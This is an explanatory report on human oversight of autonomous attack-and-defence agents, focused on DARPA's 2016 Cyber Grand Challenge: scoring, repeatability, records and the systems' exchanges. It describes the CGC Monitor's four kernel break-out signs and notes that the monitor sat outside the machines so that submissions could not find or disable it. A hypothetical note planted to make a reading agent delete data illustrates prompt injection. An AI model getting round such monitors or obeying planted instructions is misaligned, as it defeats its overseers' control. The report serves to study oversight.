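# Overseeing autonomous agents that attack and defend each other faster than humans can follow

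## What it means to oversee a conflict between machines

In automated cyber conflict, some computer programs try to break into software and others defend it, while no person chooses the individual moves. It became a public event in August 2016, when the US defence research agency DARPA set seven such programs against one another for nearly twelve hours. The agency's page on the event, *CGC*, describes it as the world's first hacking tournament between machines. In 2025 the final of a later DARPA competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran for 143 hours without human access to the competing systems. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on autonomous defence, lists real intrusions from 2025 and 2026 in which AI agents did most or all of the work. An agent in this sense is a program that uses a language model to choose each step, carries it out with ordinary software tools and reads the result before choosing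 the next.

These conflicts can run at machine speed, meaning that the programs can exchange several moves before a person could understand the first. People still own the programs and are responsible for what they do. Oversight means having enough control to prevent or stop harm, and enough knowledge to explain it, for people to meet that responsibility.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

Break-ins of this kind start from mistakes in software. The US standards institute, NIST, lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*, and the plainest is an "error, flaw, or mistake in computer software" that lets the software do something nobody intended. CERT/CC, a centre that handles reports of such flaws, defines an exploit as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect, which may be no more than showing that the flaw exists. Organizers, the people who build, referee and record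 a competition, often ask for a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that demonstrates a flaw in a way the referee can check automatically. A patch is a change to a program meant to remove a flaw, though it may miss the flaw or break something else. A cyber reasoning system (CRS) is a program that finds, proves and repairs flaws without human help.

Lin's *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace* uses a filing cabinet to distinguish the parts of an attack. The flaw is a lock that is easy to pick. It matters only if the burglar can reach the cabinet, so a bad lock is safe enough on the International Space Station. Once the lock is picked, the burglar may destroy or alter the papers. Lin calls this last part the payload. Spying and sabotage can use the same route and the same flaw, and differ only in the payload.

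### A contest with two entrants

Capture the flag (CTF) is a security contest in which entrants score by defending software or proving they have broken into it. In an attack–defence contest, every entrant runs the same services, defends its own copies and attacks everyone else's. ENOWARS's player guide, *Playing a CTF*, sets out the usual rules, which an invented service will illustrate.

Suppose the organizers write a service called Locker. It stores a short note under a name and a password, and returns the note to whoever supplies both. They leave one mistake in it. If the password is blank, the program skips the check. Two entrants, Alder and Birch, each receive an identical machine running Locker and have an hour to study it before the network between the machines opens.

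Every few minutes the organizers' game server stores a flag, a secret string of characters, in both copies of Locker. It stores the flag as an ordinary customer would, and later uses the right password to check whether it is still there. Alder's program finds the mistake first. It asks Birch's Locker for the note with a blank password, receives the flag and submits it for attack points, while Birch loses defence points. New flags keep arriving, so Alder's program repeats the theft until Birch's program installs a patch. If the patch blocks everyone, the theft stops, but the game server cannot fetch its flag either, and Birch loses points for letting the service fail. Birch cannot let the game server in and keep Alder out, because the router gives all game traffic the same sender address.

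The refereeing is automatic. *CTF Gameserver*, the software used to run a contest called FAUST CTF, has one component that synchronizes the rounds and others that place flags, retrieve them and test every entrant's services.

### Before, during and after

Birch's owner can exercise oversight before, during and after the contest. Beforehand, the owner can set limits, for example that the program may patch Locker but may not touch any machine outside the game. During the contest, the owner can watch and intervene. Afterwards, the owner can reconstruct what happened, either from telemetry (the logs, traces and events that a system sends out while it runs) or by replay, which means running a recorded event again under the same conditions. Accountability depends on this reconstruction, because no one can fairly be held responsible for an act that cannot be established. Baum and Laux (2026) call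 these three modes anticipatory, synchronous and asynchronous in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, their taxonomy of human involvement in AI systems.

Two much-used phrases describe what a person does in the middle period. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the idea of a human in the loop to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and the weapons debate already had both phrases in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012). Baum and Laux describe the difference as one between a gate and a switch. Nothing passes a gate until someone opens it, whereas a process with a switch runs until someone throws it. (They stretch "on the loop" to cover rule-setting and later review as well, because those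 too correct a process that runs without the corrector. The narrower sense, live watching, is the useful one where speed is the issue.)

Speed weakens the gate and the switch in different ways. The gate still works, but it slows the program to its owner's pace. If Birch's owner takes four minutes to approve a patch, Alder's program has four more minutes to collect flags. The owner may be tempted to approve everything immediately, but Baum and Laux point out that a person who does that is in the loop without overseeing anything. The switch doesn't slow the program, but it helps only if the person can understand the situation in time. Baum and Laux's test for live oversight is whether an intervention can arrive before the decision takes effect, however short the interval. A car's automatic emergency brake fails that test because it acts too fast for anyone to correct. Human Rights Watch had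 already argued that supervision of a weapon can be so limited that a human on the loop is in effect out of it.

Stopping an agent late may also fail to undo the damage, for example if it has already copied a secret. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks may not work on agents whose actions are irreversible. According to *BlueSTAR*, ordinary security teams have so far used scripts for routine responses and relied on analysts to judge which alerts are real and choose the remedy, a division that was sound as long as attacks moved at human speed.

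The remaining option is to set limits in advance, which take effect at whatever speed the program runs. Someone can adjust the emergency brake's sensitivity beforehand, even though nobody can interrupt it. Baum and Laux think this kind of oversight may still work for fast, opaque agents where the reactive kinds fail. Its weakness is that someone must foresee the situation. The limits therefore need to be revised based on what happened last time, which depends on how well people can reconstruct it.

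### Four questions

An overseer may want to know what happened, who did it, which component did it, and why. Good evidence on one of these questions can be useless for answering another.

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) makes a similar separation for intrusions by people. Investigators can use forensic traces to work out how an intruder got in, but they have to form and test hypotheses about the motive. Uncertainty tends to grow as they move from the technical question to the political one, and more technical detail does not necessarily reduce it.

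Attribution to a party means establishing who carried out an act. Lin writes that this is hard using only clues at the scene, but sometimes possible when investigators also draw on every other source of intelligence. One difficulty he lists, the need for a rapid response, is directly relevant to conflicts between machines. It cuts the investigation short and makes a mistaken answer more likely.

Attribution to a component means establishing which part of a system produced an act, and on what grounds. Alder's entry might consist of a planning agent, several helpers that it starts and stops, and some conventional scanning tools, all on one machine. In *ExecWeave*, a system for tracing such software, Wong and Chen (2026) separate what an agent reported from what the machine observed. An agent's report that it issued a command does not prove that the command ran, and the operating system's record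 of a file change does not show which agent intended it. Matching the two by time is unreliable when several agents work at once, and Wong and Chen argue that blaming the wrong agent can do more damage than answering "unknown". Their tool makes no link when it finds several candidates, but their tests show that it can still make a false one when evidence is missing. Close observation also slows the software. On three test workloads, their portable recorder added between 62 and 409 per cent to the median running time, a large delay for a program competing on speed.

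Even a complete log of a failure may not reveal what caused it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and asked language models to identify the agent and the step responsible. The best method named the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent. These results come from the models of early 2025 and are weak evidence of how well current ones would do.

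*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) describes a difficulty that better models would not remove. If an agent works under instructions from two people at once, and the log records each action but not the instruction behind it, the same log is consistent with different ways of assigning the actions to the two people, so it cannot show which assignment is true. The paper's worked example fails because its two supposedly rival assignments pick out the same three actions, but the general argument does not depend on the example. The proposed remedy is to attach the authority to each action as it happens, which works for an owner who controls the agent, but an intruder has no reason to do this.

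The last question, why, can stay open even when the log is perfect. Take the contest again:

- At 14:02:07 a connection from Alder's machine reaches Birch's Locker and sends a blank password.
- It receives three notes. The third contains a sentence, planted by Birch, telling any program that reads it to delete the second.
- At 14:02:09 the connection deletes the second note and closes.

If the log holds every byte and the clocks are right, it establishes what happened, but not why. Alder's owner may have told the program to do damage wherever it could. The deletion could also have been a botched attempt to remove traces of the visit, or a test of whether the program could write as well as read. Or the program may have obeyed the sentence Birch planted. The log shows that the sentence was there, but it cannot show that the sentence had any effect.

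Alder's own files would help, especially the instructions and any text in which the agent set out its plan. But a plan is also the agent's own report, and *AgentSight* (2025), another tracing system, treats the gap between high-level intent and the machine's low-level actions as the central problem of monitoring agents. Mishra and Sharad state explicitly that even their improved records do not distinguish intent from error or manipulation.

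The same gap is dangerous between states. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of a possible crisis between the United States and China, notes that laying the groundwork for a future attack is hard to distinguish from espionage. Lin adds that an intruder with a two-way channel can replace the payload remotely, so a program correctly judged to be only gathering information today may be destructive tomorrow.

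### Escalation and adaptation

Escalation is a series of moves, each responding to the last, in which the means grow stronger or the harm spreads. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a monograph written to help the US Air Force manage escalation, adds that the increase must cross a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. It also counts one-sided steps, which the definition here leaves out. The amount of violence is a poor guide to whether a conflict has escalated. The first firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 caused more death and damage than the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, yet leaders on both sides saw Hiroshima as the start of a new phase.

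In adaptation, by contrast, each side changes its method but the stakes stay fixed. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) give an almost pure example in *Digital Red Queen*. They had language models write programs for Core War, a game in which small programs fight for control of a simulated computer by making each other crash. They developed each new program against all its predecessors. The programs became more robust from round to round, but the prize was always control of one simulated computer.

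Alder and Birch could trade a thousand exploits and patches in an hour and still only be adapting. They would escalate in two moves if Birch's program, unable to patch Locker, knocked Alder's machine off the network and Alder's program responded by attacking the router that every entrant depends on. The threshold is easy to find here because the rules name the machines that entrants may attack and put all others off-limits. In other conflicts, as *Dangerous Thresholds* stresses, thresholds exist in the minds of the participants. One side may not know where the other's thresholds are, and a program stays within a threshold only if its makers have managed to build that limit into it.

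The monograph calls it almost axiomatic that people escalate with weapons and that weapons do not escalate by themselves. That is harder to defend when an agent selects its own next move, because its owner may have chosen to deploy it without choosing the step that escalated the conflict.

### Two agents, two owners

The owner of a single agent can in principle collect a full record of its instructions, the model's output, the commands and their effects. When two agents oppose each other, neither owner holds both logs. In the Locker example, Alder's owner knows the program's instructions, and Birch's owner knows that the sentence in the third note was bait. Explaining the deletion may require both facts, and the owners have strong reasons not to share them.

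Each side also gains by misleading the other. Birch may set up a honeypot, a false weakness planted to draw an attacker away from real ones, and Alder's log will then record a successful break-in that achieved nothing. An attacker gains if its traffic seems to come from somebody else. Lin describes the extreme case, which he calls catalytic escalation, where a third party attacks A and makes B appear responsible. A then strikes back at B, which believes the attack was unprovoked. Automated replies leave less time to discover the mistake.

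Control is divided among the owners, just as knowledge is. Alder's owner can stop only Alder's program. Stopping it while Birch's program is still attacking means taking losses, so each owner has a motive to keep its own program running, even an owner who no longer understands what is happening.

Contests avoid part of this problem because a referee can see all sides. The organizers build the network, know which flaws they planted and operate the router that hides the entrants from one another. In 2016, DARPA went further by using an isolated, purpose-built network and making a public, high-fidelity recording one of the event's aims. With records like these, investigators can establish what happened and who did it, and may be able to replay it. To find out which component acted and why, they depend on the entrants' own telemetry. Because the rules fix the stakes, contests provide a lot of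 evidence about adaptation but very little about escalation.

On real networks, no referee records what both sides do. The victim has only its own logs, which may be incomplete, so investigators must infer what the attacker did. Escalation matters most on these networks because the harm is real and no rules limit it, but they also have the poorest records.

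## How the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge was instrumented and recorded

DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in a Las Vegas hotel on 4 August 2016. Seven cyber reasoning systems, each on its own bank of high-performance computers, played an attack-and-defence contest over 96 rounds and 82 services that none of them had seen before. The prizes were $2 million, $1 million and $750,000. That evening DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) named Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, as presumptive winner. The result was provisional because DARPA still had to consult its event monitors about the scores and the integrity of the contest.

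DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) prohibited human help with any of the reasoning, from analysing the programs to writing the patches. In *CGC Monitor*, a talk on the contest's integrity checks, Thompson and Vidas (2018) recalled that once play began, the people who had built the systems could only watch. They couldn't restart a service or change any software, so their only control was through what they had programmed beforehand. Under DARPA's (2016) plan for the day, however, the organizers could lengthen any pause between rounds if something threatened the event, and after 40 rounds the programme manager could end it for the same reason.

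The organizers also wanted to convince outsiders that nobody was helping the computers. They put the computers on a raised stage surrounded by an air gap, so that any extra network cable would be visible. DARPA's *Lights, Not Las Vegas Style, August 4th, noon PDT* quotes the electrician who wired the hall under orders to leave every cable in view: "For us, it looks ugly." The referees' record, DARPA's *CFE Event Log* (2016), states that on the day before the final, one person unplugged each team's cables while another verified it, and an official cut a cable. During play, a robot carried data off the stage on optical discs, which moved in one direction only.

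Inside the air gap, the seven systems had no direct contact with one another. To attack, a system uploaded a proof of vulnerability and named its target, and one of the organizers' machines launched the attack. Another of their machines sent ordinary customer traffic. Both kinds of traffic passed through a network filter that the defender could program before reaching the defended services. Each system collected software and submitted moves over a two-way cable, and received a copy of the traffic to its own services over a one-way cable, with nothing to identify the sender. The organizers knew who was behind every attack because they had launched it themselves, while the victim could rely only on the contents of the message.

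### The pace of play

Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an online archive of the event, lists the start as 16:00:45 UTC and the end as 01:13:17 the next day. Those times give a duration of 9 hours, 12 minutes and 32 seconds, shorter than the nearly twelve hours also reported. Over 96 rounds, that averages about 5 minutes 45 seconds per round, including pauses.

Rounds were designed to be a little shorter than they turned out to be. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus* describes 270 seconds of play followed by at least 30 seconds for scoring. With 30-second pauses, 96 rounds would have taken eight hours. The actual pause must therefore have averaged about 75 seconds. Rounds took more than six minutes each in the morning, when the systems had only reached their 29th round by noon, three hours in, and about five and a half minutes after that. The contest reached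 its last round 47 minutes before the planned cut-off at 7 p.m. local time.

The rules put a ceiling on the number of attacks. Each of the 7 systems had 6 opponents, about 15 services were in play at a time, and a system could throw at most 10 proofs of vulnerability per round at any one service of any one opponent:

7 × 6 × 15 × 10 = 6,300 attacks a round

That would be 23 attacks a second over 270 seconds of play. For the whole contest, allowing for the few rounds with fewer services, the maximum is 597,240 attacks. These figures are limits set by the rules, not counts of actual attacks. To reach the maximum, every system would have had to fire ten times at every target in every round, whether or not it had an attack that worked, and only a few teams fired without one.

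In a single round, a defending system could receive up to 900 attacks and as many as 1,050 legitimate tests of each service, or about 15,750 tests in all. The organizers deliberately mixed the attacks with the tests so that the system would have to work out which connections were hostile.

Individual moves were much slower. If a system submitted a patched service in round 20, the organizers took that service offline for round 21, let the other six systems inspect the new version, and put it into operation in round 22. A person watching one service on one machine might have followed the moves, though not the reasons for them. The contest as a whole was too much for a human observer to follow, mainly because about 105 copies of the services were in play at once.

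The public saw a small, edited part of the final. Doors opened at 3:30 p.m., and DARPA's event brochure, *World's First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*, scheduled the main show for 5:00 p.m., when little more than an hour of play remained. Commentators explained animations of what DARPA called the "otherwise inscrutable" workings of the machines. *Behind CGC* (Makowski, 2019), an organizer's retrospective, includes mining the final's data for televised stories among the work behind the scenes.

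### Scoring without judges

With this many submissions, no panel of experts could have marked the contest by hand. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, an account by the people who designed the scoring, explain that every measure had to be one that a machine could take. For each service in each round, a system's score was

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

and the total was the sum over all services and rounds. In the final, the three terms worked as follows.

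| Term | Possible values | How the organizers set it |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 0 to 1 | Does the service still pass its tests, and without using much more time, memory or storage than the original? |
| Security | 1 or 2 | 1 if any opponent broke the service in that round, otherwise 2 |
| Evaluation | 1 to 2 | 1 plus the share of the six opponents whose copies the system broke |

If a system keeps a service at 0.9 availability, no opponent breaks that service, and the system breaks three of its opponents' six copies, it earns 100 × 0.9 × 2 × 1.5 = 270 points out of a possible 400. Multiplying the terms was meant to make all three skills matter, since a system earns nothing for a service that doesn't work, however secure it is.

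The cap of ten throws kept systems from taking a service down by flooding it with traffic. The round offline penalized every replacement by setting availability to zero, much as downtime costs a business money. For a system that breaks nobody else's copy, an untouched service earns 200 points a round and a broken one earns 100. If opponents are already breaking the service every round, a good patch loses 100 points while the service is down and gains 100 in each round afterwards, so the system recovers the loss after one round back in operation. If nobody is attacking successfully, the same patch loses 200 points and gains nothing. Price and colleagues report that the penalty led some teams to delay their replacements and to avoid replacing any service twice.

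Automatic measurement also had weaknesses. To encourage patches that corrected the particular flaw, rather than general hardening that only makes flaws harder to exploit, the organizers penalized extra memory and processor time. But the services were so small that one extra page of memory could reduce the availability score to zero. To make small additions less damaging, the organizers padded each program with an embedded PDF and a pointless calculation over its contents. Teams found that they could remove the padding and use the freed memory and processor time for general hardening. Many of the replacement programs then used less memory and time than the originals, and the scoring could not penalize them for leaving the flaw in place.

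The organizers also did not tell teams exactly which processor time they were measuring, and instead gave them a practice opponent they could use to work it out. They did this partly to stop teams from gaming the measure, but some teams built wrong models of it. Price and colleagues now advise making metrics transparent.

### Making a round repeatable

The organizers wanted to be able to rerun a round with the same inputs and get the same scores, so that no one had to take the scores on trust. To do this, they had to control everything that makes a computer behave differently from one run to the next.

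The organizers began by controlling randomness. Programs often request random numbers from the operating system, and an attack may succeed or fail depending on which numbers it gets. In the final, every random number available to the services and the attacks came from a generator with a known seed, a starting value that determines the whole sequence. Whoever chose the seed could in principle have predicted the game. Thompson and Vidas describe how the organizers mixed contributions from DARPA and all the teams, so that no single party controlled the result, and committed to the seeds in advance. The referees' log also records that they exported "commitment hashes" for the event plan two nights before the final. Such a hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Publishing it early lets others check later that nobody has altered the file, without revealing the contents in the meantime.

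The services ran on DECREE, an operating system made for the contest. It offered programs only seven system calls (requests a program can make of the operating system), while an ordinary operating system offers hundreds. This left far fewer sources of variation and places to hide an attack on the contest itself.

Response time was harder to measure consistently. The organizers used clock time because they expected teams to shift work onto the network filter and wanted to penalize the resulting delay. But when a service finishes almost immediately, small differences in scheduling or network traffic change the measurement a lot. Price and colleagues got repeatable timings only after moving all the infrastructure to the FreeBSD operating system and tuning it carefully. They advise later organizers to avoid clock time altogether. Where the organizers could not make a measurement steady enough,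 they changed the scoring to limit its effect.

### The CGC Monitor

Repeating a round would have been of little use if a competitor had secretly taken over the machine that ran it. Many of the people who built the competing systems were experts at taking over machines, and the whole programme offered up to $6.75 million in prizes, according to Thompson and Vidas. The contest rules prohibited attempts to subvert the infrastructure. DARPA did not tell the teams how it enforced the rules, on the grounds that disclosing its methods might make them ineffective.

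The CGC Monitor, one of those methods, ran the competitors' submissions a second time on a copy of the contest inside Simics, a full-system simulator. Simics imitates a whole computer, including the processor, so an unmodified operating system runs on it as if on real hardware. Intel, which supplied Simics, describes three simulated machines: one launched the attacks, one filtered the network traffic and one ran the defended services. The scored game meanwhile took place on physical computers. The Monitor observed from outside the simulated machines, so there was no monitoring program inside them for a submission to find and switch off.

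It watched the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls everything else on the machine. Whenever a competitor's patch, attack or filter was running, the Monitor looked for four signs of a break-out:

- a return instruction in the kernel with no matching call, which suggests that someone is chaining together fragments of existing code
- a change to the tables that govern which memory a program can reach
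- a change to a program's user credentials
- the execution of kernel code that had no reason to run at that moment

This took 32 blade servers and many thousands of simulations. The Monitor checked every patch and proof of vulnerability and found no attempt to subvert the infrastructure.

That is decent evidence that no one broke out in any of the four ways, on software whose legitimate behavior the organizers fully understood. It is weaker evidence that no one used a method they had not thought of. The Monitor also depended on hand-built knowledge of one operating system, and Intel's summary stresses that a generic monitor would have been pointless. Thompson and Vidas hoped to extend the tool to ordinary systems, where a program can make hundreds of different requests instead of seven.

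The Monitor did not judge tactics that stayed within the game. After scoring, one team's attacks slowed the victim's other services, which made it hard to tell why a service was performing poorly. Price and colleagues did not work out whether the tactic changed anyone's score.

After the final, Thompson used the same simulator to investigate which flaws the successful attacks had exploited. An attack that crashes a program shows that something is wrong but reveals almost nothing about what. The patches didn't help identify the flaws either, because they were mostly general hardening. According to *Reverse Engineering in Reverse* (Thompson, 2018), the systems found and exploited specific flaws but didn't patch them.

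He ran the computer backwards, using a simulator that saves many small checkpoints as a program runs. To find where a corrupted value came from, the simulator returns to earlier checkpoints and runs forward from each until it finds the last time the value changed. The analyst can then trace whatever produced that value in the same way, and so work back to the mistake.

The 82 services contained 109 planted flaws. The systems proved vulnerabilities in 20 services, half of them through attacks that the services' authors had not planned. Six of these attacks exploited flaws the authors did not know about, and four exploited planted flaws in unplanned ways. In an earlier summary, Chris Eagle, one of the organizers, had counted "at least 5" unintended vulnerabilities. Even with the source code, the inputs and a list of the planted flaws, the organizers needed specialized tools and an analyst's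 time to work out what had happened inside these programs.

### What DARPA published, and what was missing

DARPA had promised to log everything the systems sent out during the final and to publish the logs. The released collection holds every replacement service, network filter and proof of vulnerability the systems fielded. It also has an execution trace for each attack that communicated with its target, which is a step-by-step record of the instructions a program carried out. Each successful attack has a further forensic trace. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* archive adds virtual machines for running the services, source code for many of the tools, and software for visualizing what happened in a round.

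The round data came as a 13-gigabyte archive that unpacks to about 37 gigabytes, according to fuzyll (2016), a security researcher who analysed it independently. Each of the 96 folders has a file of scores and actions. fuzyll found little documentation and had to infer the meaning of several fields. For example, the scores listed for each round turned out to be running totals. The scoring formula was hard to find in print, and the broadcast had shown two contradictory versions. In April 2017 Dan Guido, who had given a keynote on the contest, still thought DARPA had not released the raw data, and Eagle had to tell him on a mailing list where it was. Manouchehri (2017), trying to sort several thousand unusual program files, asked on the same list whether there were any official notes on the folder structure.

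Stortz (2017) complained that the release lacked the kernel used in the final and the code that measured the scores, which "prevents a lot of analysis". Eagle (2017) agreed that the measuring code was missing but thought it mattered only to someone who wanted to repeat the performance measurements. Most of the successful attacks would replay on the public virtual machines.

Some of the successful attacks would not replay, and releasing more code wouldn't have fixed that. A program can read identifying information from the processor, which varies by model. Some of the attacks relied on the values returned by the processors in the final, so replaying them requires the same hardware or something that returns the same values. The public version of the operating system also differed internally from the one in the final, although the organizers had worked hard to make the two look identical to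 programs running on them. The design for reproducible scores worked best for the organizers, who had the original machines and all the code. An outsider could replay most of the successful attacks but could not independently recompute the scores.

The record contains the least information about the systems' own reasoning. Each folder also includes a file on the competing computers, and the lines that fuzyll reproduces from it give cooling power, water temperature and a water valve setting. These readings would help diagnose a hardware failure, but they would not explain why a system chose one move over another. The teams had to submit technical papers describing the final state of their systems, but DARPA did not intend to disclose those papers outside the government.

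Price and colleagues interviewed the teams to explain odd behaviour by their systems. One system generally replaced a service only after an opponent had broken it, then never changed that service again, even when the organizers' feedback showed that the replacement had zero availability. Judging from the record alone, this could have been a deliberate decision to avoid another round offline. The team told them that, at the last minute, it had removed the logic for responding to poor availability. The behaviour appears to have been a bug, and the organizers learned its origin only because the team was willing to tell them.

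### A system that did nothing

fuzyll used the public scores to compare the systems with a hypothetical one that never attacked and never patched. This idle system would have kept full availability. For each service, it would have earned 200 points in any round when no one had a working attack on that service, and 100 points otherwise. fuzyll assumed that an attack that worked against any real entrant would also have worked against the idle one. The idle system's total would have been 258,500 points, enough for third place and $750,000.

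| System | Total points |
|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 |
| Xandra | 262,036 |
| Idle system (calculated) | 258,500 |
| Mechaphish | 254,452 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 |
| Galactica | 247,534 |
| Jima | 246,437 |
| Crspy | 236,248 |

fuzyll attaches two caveats. The calculation trusts the organizers' scores for each round, which fuzyll had no means of auditing completely. And it may be too generous to the idle system. If an attack arrived after all the real entrants had patched, it would have failed against them and left no success in the data, yet it might have worked on a machine that had never patched anything.

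The idle system's third place is less secure than it looks, because the estimate may be too generous to it. Its 258,500 points imply that it would have lost a service 259 times, out of 1,422 combinations of service and round, and another 41 losses would have put it behind Mechaphish. Running every submitted attack against the original services would settle the question, but fuzyll considered that too much work. The comparison also leaves the real entrants' scores unchanged, although they could have earned extra evaluation points by breaking an unpatched opponent.

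The broader finding is better supported, because Price and colleagues reach a similar one from the organizers' side. Opponents broke only 20 of the 82 services, so systems that patched in advance often lost points for a round offline and gained nothing. They would have scored better by waiting for a successful attack before patching. In the 2015 qualifying event, an idle system would have scored zero, because the organizers attacked every submission with their own proofs of vulnerability. They dropped those attacks from the final because they expected the services to change too much for the attacks to keep working. fuzyll still thinks the design was sound and that the result reflects how difficult the task was and how incomplete the systems were.

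According to fuzyll, Mayhem, the winner, did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds because it was taking too long to receive data. The score table fits this account. Mayhem's score is identical to the idle system's in every round from 71 to 94 (rounds are numbered from 0). Mayhem built its whole lead over the idle system in the first 30 rounds and scored slightly worse than it over the remaining 66. Thirty rounds lasted nearly three hours, and because human help was banned, Mayhem's owners could not have fixed the fault even if they had spotted it at once.

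## What the 2016 machines did to one another

Mayhem sat idle for the last 30 rounds, but its opponents went on attacking, patching and deceiving one another. The scores show little of this, so analysts had to go through the attacks, patches and network traffic round by round to see how the systems behaved towards each other. A year later, one of these analysts, Jordan Wiens, described the best-known case of two of the systems apparently responding to each other.

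### An exchange in four moves

Wiens (2017), in *DARPA CGC Recap*, a message to a security mailing list, set out the exchange as follows:

1. One system broke into a rival's service and stole secret data. It disguised the part of its message that would have shown which data it was after.
2. The rival submitted a patch as quickly as the rules allowed. The patch was a general one that made a common method of attack fail.
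3. The attacker sent a reworked attack that got past the patch, but the new version lacked the disguise.
4. The defender installed a network filter that recognized the undisguised part and blocked the attack.

Wiens wrote that all this took less time than very good human hackers would need to get the first attack working, at least with unfamiliar tools and under stress. He gave no duration, but the contest's timing sets a minimum. Team Shellphish (2017), which built Mechaphish, explains in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* that a new attack took effect one round after it was submitted, and a patch or filter two rounds after. Rounds lasted at least five minutes, so at least three full rounds, or 15 minutes, must have passed between the first theft and the filter. A person with good tools who watched only that pair might have kept up with the moves.

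Wiens wrote that the analysts had no idea why the systems acted as they did, because the systems were "black boxes" to anyone outside the teams. Some of the teams he spoke to couldn't explain their own systems' behaviour either, because they lacked logs or had built the system in a way that made it hard to tell which component had started which action.

Mechaphish's makers published its design in *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018). The machine had about 100,000 lines of code, split into small components that ran separately and stored their results in a central database. One component scheduled the work, others searched for flaws and built attacks and patches, and another chose what to submit, using its own tests and the referees' feedback. Because several components contributed to every submission, an investigator would need a record from each of them to tell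 which one was responsible for it.

The four moves look like responses to one another, but some of that may be coincidence. The patch came from a standard set that the defender applied to some programs anyway. Price and colleagues report that one team's system replaced all but three of its services, and another's replaced half, apparently without regard to whether anyone had exploited them. They also found that the few network filters in the final were simple ones that cut off any connection that appeared to contain a reference to the secret data. The filter in Wiens's example matches that description, so the defender may have installed a stock filter without diagnosing this attack. The attacker may also have had several versions of the attack ready. Mechaphish, for example, tried multiple techniques on each type of crash it found.

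Wiens may also have selected a coincidence. He called this one of his favourite moments and didn't say how many similar exchanges he had found. With seven systems and 82 services, some patches would have closely followed attacks by chance. Still, two well-timed defences in a row make a real reaction more likely than not.

One could test this by running the defending system again without the attack and checking whether it submitted the same patch and filter. The organizers had made rounds repeatable, but replaying the recorded moves would not show whether the system would have made different ones. The test requires the competing system itself, and by January 2017 only Shellphish had released its system.

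Whatever prompted the moves, both sides adapted their methods without escalating. The stakes remained one service's secret data and the points attached to it. The contest left little room for escalation, because the organizers launched every attack themselves, and only at the service the attacker had named. The final therefore provides almost no evidence about whether these systems would have escalated if they could have.

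### Found or copied

A system could attack successfully without having discovered the flaw itself. Each system received the traffic sent to its own services, so one with good monitoring could replay that traffic on a private copy, identify the connections that had broken the service, and send the same input to its opponents. Wiens (2017), in *CGC Wrapup Video*, confirmed that such copying was "absolutely a thing". Aitel (2017), in *DARPA CGC Recap*, objected that it spoiled the data somewhat, because nobody could tell which flaws the systems had found themselves and which they had learned from opponents' attacks.

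One service in the final, a text game written by Lok Yan of the Air Force Research Laboratory, illustrates the problem. Its archive page, Yan's *Challenge Information*, lists each attack's source, target and result. The table below gives the number of opponents whose copy of the game each system broke. A dash means the archive lists no attack by that system.

| Round | 57 | 58 | 59 | 60 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
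|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Xandra | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Mechaphish | – | – | – | – | – | – | 6 | 6 |
| Crspy | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 6 |
| Jima | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rubeus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mayhem | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Mechaphish broke all six opponents' copies of the service in round 63, and Crspy did the same a round later. Both had been receiving working attacks since round 57. They may have copied one of these, or their own searches may have taken longer. Thompson and Vidas found that the systems had all exploited the same flaw in the same way. Copying would produce that result, but so would a service with one flaw much easier to find than the rest. Jima and Rubeus also received working attacks but failed in every round shown, so receiving one did not guarantee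 success.

The table also shows that nobody broke Mechaphish's or Rubeus's copy of the game from round 59 to round 62, but in round 63 Galactica and Xandra each broke both. Two attackers are unlikely to have overcome two separate defences at the same moment, so the defences were probably no longer in place. The archive doesn't show why the attacks worked again. Price and colleagues describe a system that restored the original program whenever the referees reported that its replacement was performing badly, and something similar may have happened here.

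Aitel (2017), in *CGC Wrapup Video*, had similar trouble with another service, which Mechaphish broke first and Mayhem later. He could not tell whether Mayhem was replaying Mechaphish's attack, whether Mechaphish had patched its own copy, or why Mayhem's attack later stopped working against one opponent.

### Traps inside the patches

While a patched service was offline, every opponent could download and study the new version. The organizers had hoped that systems would look for flaws that a rival's patch had introduced by accident, but some teams used the downloads to set traps.

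Rubeus added a fake flaw, or honeypot, to most of its patches. The flaw was easy to find and exploit on the kind of computer a rival would use for analysis, but the patched program made it unreachable on the hardware used in the final, so an attack on it would succeed in the rival's own tests and then fail in the game. Price and colleagues saw several teams use such attacks, and Wiens reports that on multiple occasions a team abandoned an attack that was earning points and pursued the fake flaw instead.

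Dropping a working attack does not by itself show that the honeypot worked. Price and colleagues describe another system that at least twice replaced a successful attack with random guesses, possibly because of a fault in its logic. The evidence for the honeypot is stronger because the new attacks were designed for a flaw that Rubeus had invented.

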